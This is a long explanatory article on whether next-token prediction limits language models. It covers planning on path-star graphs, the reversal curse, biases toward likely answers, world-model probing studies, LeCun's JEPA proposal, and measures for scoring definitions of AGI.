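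Another experiment gives reason to doubt that the task is about planning. Before answering, the model had to write a list pairing the first node of each arm with the last node of that arm. This only requires following each arm to its end, without choosing between them, yet just 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could find the first and last nodes and put them in numerical order, but could not match them up. The difficult part seems to be reassembling an arm from shuffled links.

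Models did learn the task easily when their training examples listed the arm's nodes in reverse order before giving the answer. A chain of thought would therefore remove the difficulty if the model used the right one. It might not, since models that were free to list the nodes in any order did not discover the reverse order.

None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, even though the largest had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm. Frydenlund concludes that path-star is a poor stand-in for planning in general. Bachmann and Nagarajan had suspected, but did not test, that the same failure would affect story writing, where an author must plan a backstory before describing the conflict that it later helps to resolve. Natural text contains problems of many lengths, and summaries and reviews that state the outcome first, so in this respect it is closer to Frydenlund's mixed training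 data than to the original task.

### Predicting further ahead

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, kept the shuffled links but changed the training objective. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, a model trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 per cent accuracy however much data it received. A model trained to predict one extra token ahead reached 100 per cent with half a million graphs. Both models generated one token at a time when tested, so autoregressive generation cannot have caused the first model's failure.

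Huang and colleagues then removed the shortcut by replacing the star with a binary tree, in which the path forks at every intermediate node. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. They explain the advantage with a proof for a two-layer transformer on a three-node path. When the model must also predict the node after next, which here is the goal, its first layer gets a separate training signal and learns to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the middle node by following the link backwards. With next-token training, the signals to the two layers are mixed, and the layers do not learn these separate roles.

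The benefit varied greatly between two harder tasks. Predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy only from 60 to 65 per cent on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It raised accuracy from 10 to 87 per cent on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C".

Multi-token prediction doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), two versions of it failed on a graph with five arms of length five. The only method to reach perfect accuracy trained the model to predict the order in which upcoming tokens would appear. The supply of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes the weaker results of some rival methods in its tests to training on a fixed set of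 200,000 graphs. Earlier studies of those methods had generated new graphs for every training batch.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combines looking ahead with extra computation. At selected positions, the network feeds its internal vectors back into its input for several steps before it produces a token. Training compares the results of these steps with the tokens that follow. The method substantially outperformed ordinary autoregressive models on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task called ProsQA.

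| Change to the path-star task | Still next-token training with teacher forcing? | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Accuracy of one in the number of arms | Bachmann and Nagarajan |
| Write the arm from goal to start | Yes | Solved | Bachmann and Nagarajan |
| Hide the whole correct answer in training | No | Solved on some easier graphs | Bachmann and Nagarajan |
| Name a random node on the arm as the goal in training | Yes | Learnable on small graphs | Frydenlund |
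| Predict one extra token ahead | No | 100 per cent with two arms | Huang and colleagues |

The failure therefore results from a combination of the objective, the token order and the task format, and changing any one of them can remove it on small graphs. Next-token training can produce a model that looks ahead, but it can also miss an easy solution that training with a slightly different objective finds.

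### Facts learned in one direction

Token order has a more familiar effect on what models remember. A model trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" can learn to answer "Paris is the capital of which country?" and still fail on "What is the capital of France?". Researchers call this the reversal curse. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain it with the chain rule:

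P(Paris, France) = P(Paris) × P(France | Paris) = P(France) × P(Paris | France)

The two products are equal in probability theory, but a network trained on text in which Paris comes first learns only the first one, because the loss does not make its weights consistent with the second.

In a controlled test, models memorised pairs of made-up keys and values. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy was 100 per cent when the model had to produce the value from the key, and zero when it had to produce the key from the value. Adding copies of the text with all the tokens reversed did not help, because this scrambles names made of several tokens. Reversing the order of the names while keeping each one intact did help, but it requires someone to mark where each name begins and ends.

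A different objective hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and trains the model to fill them in from the rest. It gave 100 per cent accuracy in both directions without such marking. On biographies of 10,000 fictional people, next-token training again gave 100 per cent accuracy at recalling birth dates from names and zero at recalling names from birth dates. The random-hiding objective reached 68 per cent on the second task, but needed many times more training for it than for the first.

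Kitouni and colleagues call the curse an inherent failure of the next-token objective that scale cannot solve. Their experiments support this for facts that appear in only one order. Large training sets contain many well-known facts in both orders, so the problem should mainly affect obscure ones. For these it is a real weakness, because a person who learns that someone's mother is called Mary does not have to learn separately that Mary has this child.

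### Tasks with no convenient order

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a bad token order is the whole problem, in which case developers could look for a better one. Its tasks are simplified models of creative work. One was inspired by jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers," where the writer has to think of the punchline before writing the setup. In this task, the model learns a hidden family tree from examples and must produce new triples, each made up of two siblings followed by their parent.

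The efficient method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. With 10 parents and 100 children each, this requires learning about 1,000 parent-child links. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts the parent with both siblings already in its input, so it finds the parent they share and never learns to choose one in advance. It then has to learn directly which of about 100,000 pairs of children can occur together in order.

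Putting the parent first would make this task easy, but three other tasks have no order that makes them easy. In one, the model must produce triangles from a memorised graph. Each corner depends on the other two, so every order is equally hard.

Nagarajan and colleagues scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of one another. For a pretrained model with two billion parameters, adding a teacherless objective raised this share on all the tasks, and nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. The models trained only on next tokens mostly failed by copying training examples. Much smaller transformers gained little or nothing from teacherless training. A diffusion model of similar size, which starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as a transformer trained on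 next tokens.

These results show inefficiency rather than a barrier, since the researchers expect the gap to shrink with more data. They did not test reinforcement learning or chains of thought, though they doubt that listing candidates one by one would work when there are very many. A preliminary trial on summaries of news articles found only a slight gain in variety for larger models.

Nagarajan and colleagues also argue that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones. Frydenlund's results count against this. In one experiment, small models trained on branching trees could solve path-star graphs, although models trained on path-star graphs could not. Simplifying a task removes distractions, but it can also remove the easier cases that a model would have used to build up a solution.

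### Likely and unlikely answers

Researchers can test trained models for effects of next-token training on everyday behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text would favour such text even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. Decoding a shift cipher is one such task. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says.

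GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of enciphered messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time for likely answers and 53 per cent for unlikely ones. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect. In one error, the correct decoding of a message with its letters shifted by 12 places was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English and starts similarly but mostly doesn't match the message.

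Suppose the letters in a cipher support the correct word over a more common one by 20 to 1, but the more common word is 100 times as likely in ordinary text. A system that multiplies the two ratios will rate the wrong word 5 times as likely as the correct one. This is a sensible way to read a smudged letter, where the evidence is uncertain. In a cipher, however, the letters determine the word, and the system goes wrong because it can't process them reliably enough.

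Models also did better on familiar tasks than on rare ones of similar difficulty. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Almost any learner does better at what it has practised, so this contrast is weaker evidence about the training objective than the effect of likely answers, which appears even when the task stays the same.

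In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. A gap reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

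The effect of answer likelihood was more persistent. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. It did about as well on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had done on likely ones, but the difference between likely and unlikely messages was still 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1-preview also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

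McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may be biased towards likely text as it writes its reasoning, or towards lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. They suggest that running code could avoid both problems, and a harness can now let a model do this. Their figures are from 2024, so they don't measure the size of the effect in the models of 2026. But they show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's accuracy without removing this effect of its pretraining.

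### The dispute over collapsing accuracy

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four puzzles: the Towers of Hanoi, a river-crossing problem, a game of jumping checkers and block stacking. The researchers could increase the size of each puzzle step by step, and they used software to check every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Towers of Hanoi hardly helped.

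In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen raised several objections, including that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs of people cannot all cross in a boat for three under the puzzle's rules about who may be left with whom, so it was a mistake to mark models wrong for not solving these versions. But this does not explain the whole result, because a leading model had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 crossings.

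Lawsen also argued that models reached the output limit before they could finish their answers. The Towers of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At ten tokens a move, the answer for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the experiment allowed. The answer for ten disks would take only about 10,000, yet accuracy had already fallen to zero. The limit therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the earlier collapse on smaller ones. Models did well when Lawsen asked them for a program that prints the moves. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could work through the moves themselves.

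The scoring makes a collapse look sharper than it is, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer. A model that got half a per cent of its moves wrong at every size would solve five disks 86 per cent of the time, seven disks 53 per cent and ten disks less than 1 per cent, so the same kind of drop can occur without any sudden loss of ability. A steady error rate would not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, which is the most interesting part of Apple's result. Meyerson and colleagues solved the same puzzle over a million moves with a harness that divided and checked the work, so length alone is not a barrier under those conditions.

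Writers often cite two older papers alongside Apple's. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59 per cent of the time. They argued that transformers match fragments of familiar calculations instead of applying a general procedure. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper also from Apple, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell. Adding one irrelevant sentence cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent in some models. These scores are now out of date, since OpenAI credits its recent models with results on open problems in mathematics. However, success at research mathematics does not prove that irrelevant details no longer mislead a model, which only repeating the same test could show.

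Puzzle scores can measure how often a finished model fails, but they seldom reveal the cause, because models differ in their data, objective and post-training all at once. The path-star task isolates a cause, but in models trained only on that task, so a failure there proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common in large models. A developer could combine the strengths of both kinds of evidence by training a large model twice on the same data, with and without the extra objective. Multi-token prediction has improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks, according to Huang and colleagues, but Nagarajan and colleagues note that it can harm models with around 300 million parameters. The harm from plain next-token training may therefore depend on model size, and tiny transformers are a poor guide to how much it matters in the largest models.

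## Whether a text predictor models the world

A network may give wrong answers because it has a poor picture of its subject or because it uses a good picture badly. The answers often look the same in both cases, but researchers can sometimes tell the difference by examining the numbers inside the network. They look for a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, take two conditions for such a representation from the philosophical literature. Its structure must match that of what it represents, and the network must use that match to produce its output.

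### A board recovered from a list of moves

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves reliably. Whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs already on the board, and a single move can change the owner of many discs.

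The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate networks that take Othello-GPT's internal vectors as input and estimate the state of each square. The probes recovered the board, but a probe can pick up information that Othello-GPT ignores, so the researchers edited the internal vectors to represent a different board. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that Othello-GPT was using its representation of the board.

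Simple linear probes did worse than nonlinear ones in that study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, not by colour. A black disc's label therefore changes every turn, and a linear probe for "black" fails. Linear probes work with the player-based labels, and adding or subtracting a vector is enough to change the network's play. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that all learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

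### A rhyme chosen before the line

Othello-GPT is a toy model, and such structure is much harder to find in a working language model. Anthropic researchers found it for one kind of planning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

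The researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green". The model had chosen a target word and built the line towards it, although it still produced one token at a time. Next-token training can therefore produce the kind of planning that the path-star networks failed to learn. However, the plan covered only a few words, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

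### A taxi network and its map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 discs each, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would choose a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The test can also miss a difference between two positions that matters only many moves later.

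The main experiment used routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the transformers never received a map. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. On new pairs of start and destination, between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid. The first transformer gave the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

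The researchers then introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones. Anyone with a map could plan again from the new position, but two of the three networks mostly could not:

| Training routes | Valid with no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% of turns replaced | Intersections where internal vectors reliably show the taxi's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 12.7% |
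| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

The detour results come from Vafa and colleagues. The last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues, who counted an intersection if they could identify it from the network's internal state at least 90 per cent of the time.

The random-walk network handled detours well but did badly on another test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. In about half of such cases, the network accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted the network's routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer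 to the real one. They concluded that the network had not come close to recovering the street map.

Beckmann and colleagues examined the inside of the same network and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's vectors over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left one direction per intersection. During a ride, they then subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position from the network's state and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct turn for the false position in more than half of the trials. They also found what they call a goal compass, a circular pattern that encodes the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

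The routes suggested an impossible map because the network packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. When a ride has gone on for long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the direction for a wrong intersection can outweigh it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal elsewhere but not at the taxi's actual position. Training rides started nine moves from the destination, but the typical ride in the map test started 32 moves away, so the test often put the network in situations it had almost never met. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The consistency test had a similar flaw. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network had located the taxi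 correctly after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

The new analysis finds an accurate map only in the random-walk network. The other two gave excellent directions despite having a poor map, as Vafa and colleagues had said. This is probably because random walks enter and leave each intersection in many different ways, which makes an accurate map useful for prediction, while shortest routes cover far fewer combinations. Othello networks showed the same pattern in the 2024 study. One trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly when the researchers forced unusual moves on it, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Next-token prediction can therefore produce an accurate world model, but good predictions on familiar cases do not prove that it has.

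The 2024 study also tested large language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement. Another test checked whether it accepted the same further clues after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1. These models are old, and this test looked only at their answers, so it may have the same weakness as the test for the taxi network.

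### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network may also have a representation that serves the task it was trained for and little else. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be a perfect fit). The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

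F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network did badly, even though it had received some of the true forces as examples. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and it found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

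The network did not need Newton's law for its original task of predicting positions. Vafa and colleagues left out the weak pull between planets, so every orbit in the data was an ellipse, and continuing those ellipses would have been enough to predict the positions perfectly. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The force on a planet is also proportional to its mass, but that mass has hardly any effect on the planet's orbit and so is hard to infer from the positions. This may explain part of the network's failure, since the control model received the masses directly.

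Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. The network learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, it could not work out a force that depends on distance.

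Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the training inputs to make the network robust to its own small errors. The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its context to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. A network with such a short context cannot fit a whole ellipse, so it has to calculate how the motion changes. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next if the interval is short.

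This shows that transformers can learn such a law, but it is little evidence that they would find an unknown one. Liu and colleagues already knew the law when they chose the settings, and their data had only one planet per system and the same solar mass throughout. Their diagnosis also partly supports LeCun's complaint about "tokenizing the world", since cutting a continuous quantity into tokens did real harm.

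Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks keep mainly what they need to predict the next token. When they trained an Othello network to output the full board, it often got discs wrong, yet the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The taxi network also gives similar directions to intersections with the same legal turns. This grouping exists alongside a detailed map and helps the network avoid illegal turns, because confusing two such intersections does not lead to one.

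### LeCun's count of bytes

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world for any training method to make up the difference. In February 2026, he estimated that all public text on the internet amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He said that a child takes in roughly as much data through its eyes in four years, and that people upload as much to YouTube in about half an hour.

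The sums are correct. A large language model trains on some 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each come to 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. If the two optic nerves have a million fibres each and every fibre carries about one byte a second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

These totals are so close that small changes in the assumptions reverse their order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens amount to 99 terabytes at three bytes per token, or 132 terabytes at four bytes per token, a common estimate for English.

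Bytes are also a poor measure of information. Raw high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 187 megabytes a second, but streaming services send it in less than one megabyte a second because each frame is almost the same as the last. Ordinary compression shrinks text only to about a third or a quarter of its size. Text also contains the results of other people's observations. A single line in a reference book can give a boiling point that took many experiments to establish. Repetition does help a learner somewhat, since a child who sees hundreds of cups fall can work out what always happens when something falls. But children blind from birth grow up generally intelligent without any of the 115 terabytes, so general intelligence cannot require that much visual data.

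A better form of the argument is that text leaves out information about the world. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) list exact speeds, distances and forces, simultaneous events, and private perceptions among the things it omits. They add that different situations can give rise to the same sentence. For example, a reader of "He dropped the glass, and it shattered" can't tell how far the glass fell or what it landed on. More text of the same kind may never supply the missing detail.

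LeCun concluded that training "only on text" cannot lead to human-level intelligence, but the leading models are no longer trained only on text. Google has trained its Gemini models on images, audio and video as well as text since the first version in 2023, and most competitors at least accept images. Developers do not publish how much video they use, so it is hard to say how far this training makes up for the limits of text. Training on video also does not answer LeCun's objection to generative prediction of continuous data such as video.

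### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It also learns by prediction, but it predicts an abstract description of the missing data and never the data themselves. Training on video works roughly as follows:

1. The software hides part of a video clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into a set of vectors.
3. A second encoder, which is a slowly changing copy of the first, turns the complete clip into vectors.
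4. A predictor uses the vectors from the first encoder to estimate what the second one produced for the hidden part.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the estimate more accurate.

If x is the visible part, y the complete clip and m the position of the hidden part, the loss is

L = ‖ P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)ₘ ‖

where E and Ē are the two encoders, P is the predictor and Ē(y)ₘ stands for the vectors of the hidden part. In a clip of a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts pixels has to guess how every leaf will move. A JEPA encoder can leave the leaves out of its vectors and keep the trunk, the path and the person walking by.

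This freedom also allows both encoders to output the same vector for every input, in which case the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the system has learned nothing. To prevent this, developers set the second encoder's weights to a running average of the first one's instead of training them directly, which in practice usually keeps the vectors informative. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces this method with an extra penalty that makes the vectors spread out evenly.

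Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, shows how such a system can act. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how each movement would change the scene. To carry out a task, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. It uses the predictor to test many sequences of movements, picks the one predicted to end closest to the goal, makes the first movement and plans again. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and someone had to supply the picture of the goal.

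Late in 2025 LeCun left Meta to develop these ideas at a start-up, AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) calls this a reported seed round, the first large investment in a new company. In July 2026 AMI's Pascale Fung argued at ICML, a machine learning conference, that JEPA has a built-in advantage over world models that generate images, as Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports. But according to Tech Times, preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA while finding that current models were still brittle.

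A model can also learn to predict both representations and tokens. Beckmann and colleagues tested a taxi network that learned to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Its internal vectors correctly encoded 94.8 per cent of the tested streets, against 81.9 per cent for a network of the same size trained only on turns. A language model could therefore use part of LeCun's proposal and still write one token at a time.

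### A language model against a world-model agent

In a May 2026 paper, Alaswad and colleagues compare the two approaches directly. They invented a game called FLUX, played on a row of five numbers that starts as 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. On each turn a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the sum exceeds 20. If neither has happened after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers are left, and the Amplifier wins otherwise.

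A language model translated the written rules of a game into a simulator, and a reinforcement-learning agent practised in it for 30,000 games. The agent then played 600 games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It won 79 per cent and the language models won 11 per cent. The paper attributes the rest to invalid moves.

Alaswad and colleagues think the language models lost because they did not keep a lasting record of the state of the game. But the prompt showed the current row at every turn, so the models had no need to remember it. The agent also had thousands of practice games, while the language models had none. The paper's baselines cast more doubt on the explanation. Playing as the Amplifier, a simple hand-written rule that looked one move ahead, without the simulator, beat the trained agent in every game. In the same role, the language models won 10 to 16 per cent of their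 games, about as many as a player choosing moves at random (10.5 per cent). The experiment doesn't show why the language models played so badly.

The setting is also very narrow, as the researchers acknowledge by calling it an illustrative case study. FLUX is a fully visible game with a few thousand positions in play, and the three language models were all well behind the best available in May 2026. The most useful result may be that a language model wrote a working simulator from a paragraph of rules. A model with a harness that runs code could write such a simulator and use it to plan its moves.

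*The Mouth Is Not the Brain* (Niimi, 2026) gives a small example of another combination, in which a separate world model guides a language model with frozen weights. The world model learned which brands, prices and ratings occur together in smartphone reviews, and GPT-2 wrote the text. The loss on real reviews was 3.32, compared with 3.52 when GPT-2 received the same product data without the world model. The gain is modest but fits the view that a next-token predictor can be part of a larger system even if it falls short alone.

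### Robots and cars

Critics often point to physical skills, where AI's shortcomings are easiest to see. LeCun told his audience in India that no robot could yet match a cat's basic physical understanding and control. Many entrepreneurs share his interest in world models for machines that move. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations in language models.

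Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, a company that develops such models, gives a similar account in ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, a Finnish report from the Slush technology conference. He says AI has already overtaken people at many digital tasks but is still at an early stage in the physical world. He expects thousands of kinds of robots in the near future, each built for a well-defined job, and considers a general-purpose robot much harder to build than a language model. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of training data, because nobody has a record of robots' actions comparable to the text on the internet.

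Unlike LeCun's, this explanation attributes the problem more to the supply of data than to how models learn from it. General Intuition hopes to fill the gap with recordings of video games, which link each action to its consequences. It worked with the French laboratory Kyutai to build MIRA, a model trained on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League. MIRA simulates a four-player match at 20 frames a second and responds to the players' key presses. This shows that a model can learn to simulate the results of actions in one game, but a game is much more regular than a kitchen or a building site. General Intuition also has an interest in presenting games as the solution.

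Self-driving cars are further along than household robots. By July 2025 the cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered more than 100 million miles on public roads without a human driver. This is strong evidence that machines can handle a complicated physical task, but weak evidence about language models. Waymo's cars can only drive, and they use cameras, laser and radar sensors, and detailed maps that the company prepares of the areas they serve.

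How much these gaps matter for AGI depends on the definition. A system that cannot load a dishwasher could still qualify under Morris and colleagues' scheme, but the definition in OpenAI's Charter would be harder to meet, because much economically valuable work is manual.

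## Tests of general ability and their scores

Any definition of AGI based on performance needs a list of tasks, and psychologists have been compiling one for people for more than a century. They gave large groups many kinds of test and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with a single general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Almost all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

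In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities for machines. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system can earn up to ten points in each of ten domains, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists behind CHC.

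| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
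| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without hallucination | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reaction time, simple sums | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 13 of those points coming from mathematics and reasoning and 10 from vision and hearing. It did no better than GPT-4 at storing memories, retrieving them or working quickly. It scored zero for storage because it cannot keep what it learns from recent experience.

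Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a score of 100 would not guarantee that a system met the definition in OpenAI's Charter. They also specified types of task instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact items. Testers judge by hand whether a system can do each type, using the best material available at the time, so two testers may reach different totals.

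The well-educated adult in the definition is an ideal. One sample question is about the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and another is about the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults would miss both. Real people would probably score less than 100, perhaps much less.

### What the average hides

GPT-5's percentage scores in the ten domains are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, for an average of 57. An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90 per cent, which sounds close to AGI.

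The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is lowered more by weak scores than the average is. A single zero makes it zero, so GPT-5, which scored 0 on memory storage, gets 0 overall. If that score rose to 30, the average would rise only from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average for this reason. In people, the abilities depend on one another (reasoning draws on working memory, for example), and someone who does well in one broad ability tends to do well in the rest. A person's average is therefore a fair guide to each of their abilities. The scores of language models are far more uneven, so their averages reveal less. Fourati compares general intelligence to an engineered system whose weakest component limits the whole, and proposes a family of averages:

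AGIₚ = ( (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. Because no single value of p is obviously right, Fourati averages the results over the range from −1 to 1:

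AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, with p running from −1 to 1

On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get a little under 40 instead of 90.

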